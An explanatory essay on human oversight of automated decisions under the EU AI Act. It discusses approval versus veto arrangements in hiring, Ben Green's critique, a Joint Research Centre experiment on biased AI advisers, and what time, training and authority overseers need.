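Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do, but not how many errors the overseer must catch. It sets a level of automation only for remote identification, where the two-person check amounts to level 5 on the ten-step scale, but with two approvers. Other systems could comply at several levels.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications and its software recommends rejecting 900. At level 5, a rejection goes out only after a recruiter approves it, while at level 6 it goes out after five days unless she reverses it.

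| The overseer must be able to | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system | She learns which kinds of applicant it tends to misjudge | The same, plus weekly figures on whom it rejects |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A notice on the screen warns her about it | She has training, and the screen hides the score until she has read the file |
| Interpret the output | The screen shows what lowered each score | The same, plus how close each applicant came to the cut-off |
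| Override | She refuses a rejection | She reverses a rejection within five days |
| Stop | She switches the software off and reads the files herself | One button holds back every unsent rejection |

Both arrangements plausibly satisfy Article 14. The veto can catch more wrong rejections in the same time, although approval looks safer because a human approves everything. Suppose 50 of the 900 rejections are wrong. With approval, the recruiter spends one minute on each rejection, 15 hours in all, and catches 10% of the wrong ones, or five people. With the veto, she spends the same 15 hours on the 150 applicants closest to the cut-off, at six minutes each. If 24 of the wrong rejections are among them, and she catches half, that is 12 people.

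Approval would do better with other invented numbers, and a full comparison would also include the correct rejections she reverses by mistake. The result depends on rates that Article 14 doesn't require anyone to know.

The veto arrangement has a different legal problem. With some exceptions, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. The recruiter never opens the files of 750 of the rejected applicants, any of whom could invoke this right. The employer might therefore have to choose the lower level of automation, even if that leads to more wrong rejections.

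### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that people often can't perform the oversight such rules require, so the rules create a false sense of security (Green, 2022). The Parliament Magazine gives an extreme example from 2018, when a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in the United States. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes, with an operator inside who could take control, but it alerted the operator to take over only 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late to do anything useful.

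Green's second objection is that an oversight requirement can lead people to accept a bad system. Suppose a welfare office wants to use software that flags families for fraud but is often wrong. The public might never accept it if it stopped payments by itself. The office adds a caseworker to review each flag, and public opposition fades. If she has two minutes per family and approves nearly every flag, the families are no better off, but the office and the software company can now blame her for the mistakes.

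Green thinks even better-designed oversight doesn't fully address this. *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (Berkman Klein Center, 2021) quotes an op-ed he co-wrote, which warns against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to the harm algorithms do.

He proposes instead that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification democratically, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. In the example, the welfare office would have to test how many wrong flags its caseworkers catch in two minutes. If they caught hardly any, the office could not use their review as a reason to buy the software.

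The AI Act avoids part of this objection because it requires oversight in addition to other duties, such as managing risks and checking the data, and adding a reviewer doesn't exempt a system from them. Its closest equivalent to Green's first stage is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and some private firms will have to complete before they use certain high-risk systems. The Commission is collecting comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Deployers will have to describe their human oversight in the assessment and send the results to a regulator. But a description isn't evidence that the oversight works, and the assessment isn't followed by a public vote.

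Green's proposal concerns governments and is hard to apply to a private employer, which has no electorate to approve its hiring software. A small town may not be able to afford a proper test, and a test by the software company wouldn't show how the town's caseworkers perform under their own workload. Rejecting a system because its oversight fails also leaves the decision to people without software, who may be just as unfair. The proposal should therefore require a comparison between the system and people deciding unaided.

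### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, made this comparison in a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

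The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, either to hire for the sums or to lend to. They knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

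Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The table comes from the team's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

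| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums completed by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums if the recruiter had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Units repaid by the borrower | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Units if the banker had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The professionals who decided alone did no better than chance, and neither AI improved their choices. Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. They would have done better by following the AI, though probably by less than the table suggests, because the researchers trained it on the same 528 applicants and didn't test it on new ones.

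The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, they tended to choose women and Germans, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred men. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, their choices shifted towards men and Germans. The paper describes this result as discrimination against women. The detailed results in the full report give a more cautious account, in which the generic AI mainly offsets the existing preference for women and the reversal in favour of men appears among male professionals.

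People who mostly ignored the AI still picked up its bias, which can happen when the AI's remaining influence always pushes in the same direction. Suppose a tool always favours men, and recruiters follow it in one case out of ten and otherwise choose men and women equally often. Over 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman, they hire 550 men and 450 women, even though each recruiter overrules the tool often enough to feel independent.

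Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Article 14 warns overseers only about automation bias. A recruiter who took that warning seriously might reject more of a good system's advice without becoming better at spotting discrimination.

Awareness didn't seem to help much either. Despite the warning, professionals with the generic AI rated it as fair as the others rated the fair AI. Professionals' estimates of how much they had relied on the AI were also unrelated to how often they followed it, so an employer can't use overseers' own accounts to find out whether oversight works.

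The experiment is weaker evidence of how well recruiters choose in real life. Adding up numbers isn't much like a job, and the professionals couldn't ask questions or call former employers. With better information, they might have relied less on both the AI's grades and their own assumptions. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants similarly said they thought their strength was judging individual circumstances and qualities that are hard to score.

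### Accountability and dignity

Defenders of mandatory oversight can accept this evidence and still want a human involved for reasons other than catching errors. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), points out that people may not know an automated system is making decisions about them, which can give those who design and run it power over them. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) count accountability and empathy, as well as the absence of discrimination, as part of what makes a decision fair. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, consider human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases.

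A bank's software might refuse a loan because the applicant's income fell by half last year. She had been on parental leave and is now back at work. A bank employee can listen to her explanation, change the decision, and answer for it to the bank's management or a court. Even if he refuses the loan, he has treated her as someone with reasons worth hearing. The dignity argument is that people are owed this treatment when a decision affects their lives. Similarly, some women would want a radiologist to look at their mammogram even if it made no difference to accuracy.

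This is a good reply to the claim that oversight is pointless unless it reduces errors. But it doesn't justify the kind of oversight Green criticizes. A recruiter who approves a rejection in a few seconds hasn't heard the applicant, and if she has no real power to change the result, holding her accountable is unfair to her and lets her employer avoid responsibility. Accountability and dignity require a person with time to consider the case and the authority to decide it differently.

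They also suggest bringing in the human at a different point, when someone contests a decision. In the hiring example, if 5% of the 900 rejected applicants asked for a review, a recruiter could spend 20 minutes on each of the 45 cases in the same 15 hours. She would hear information that the software never had. But the applicants who complain aren't always the ones the software has wronged. Someone who expects to be turned down may not bother to ask, so the employer would still need to check a sample of the other rejections.

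### Time, training, information and authority

Article 26 sensibly requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, but a company can claim to have provided these without changing much. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that the overseer "needs a real job".

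Article 26 doesn't mention time, although "support" could include it. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's comments on how Google's staff oversee the software that protects Gmail from spam. They have many cases to review on a tight schedule, and may not be good at judging whether to ban an account. More time would help with the workload but not necessarily with their judgment. It also wouldn't help much if an overseer has stopped paying attention after many cases, so shorter sessions may also matter.

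Training would have to cover more than the existence of automation bias. Most of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had a university education and used data at work, but they couldn't tell good advice from bad. In the interviews, they asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Feedback is hard to provide in hiring because the employer doesn't see how the people it rejected would have done. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. An employer can at least show each recruiter the gender and nationality of the candidates whose rejections she reverses.

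An overseer also needs information that the software doesn't have, much as radiologists reading chest X-rays did better with background information about the patient. A recruiter who sees only the CV that the software has already scored can do little except score it again. She could learn something new from a short phone call with the applicant, but she couldn't call 900 applicants.

Authority may be the hardest condition to establish from outside. The professionals in the interviews saw themselves as representing their employer, and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. A recruiter like this may be able to reverse any rejection but never do so, because she thinks her manager likes the software's choices. Formal permission to overrule the software would change little unless the company also made clear that it wanted her to use that permission.

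The Joint Research Centre didn't vary time, training or authority, so its experiment can't show which would have helped most. An employer could test this with its own recruiters by adding fictitious applications that the software wrongly rejects, as airports add images of fake weapons to baggage scans, and counting how many the recruiters reinstate under different conditions. The Parliament Magazine's article argued, while the Act was still a draft, that the law should require tests of human oversight, but Articles 14 and 26 don't require them.
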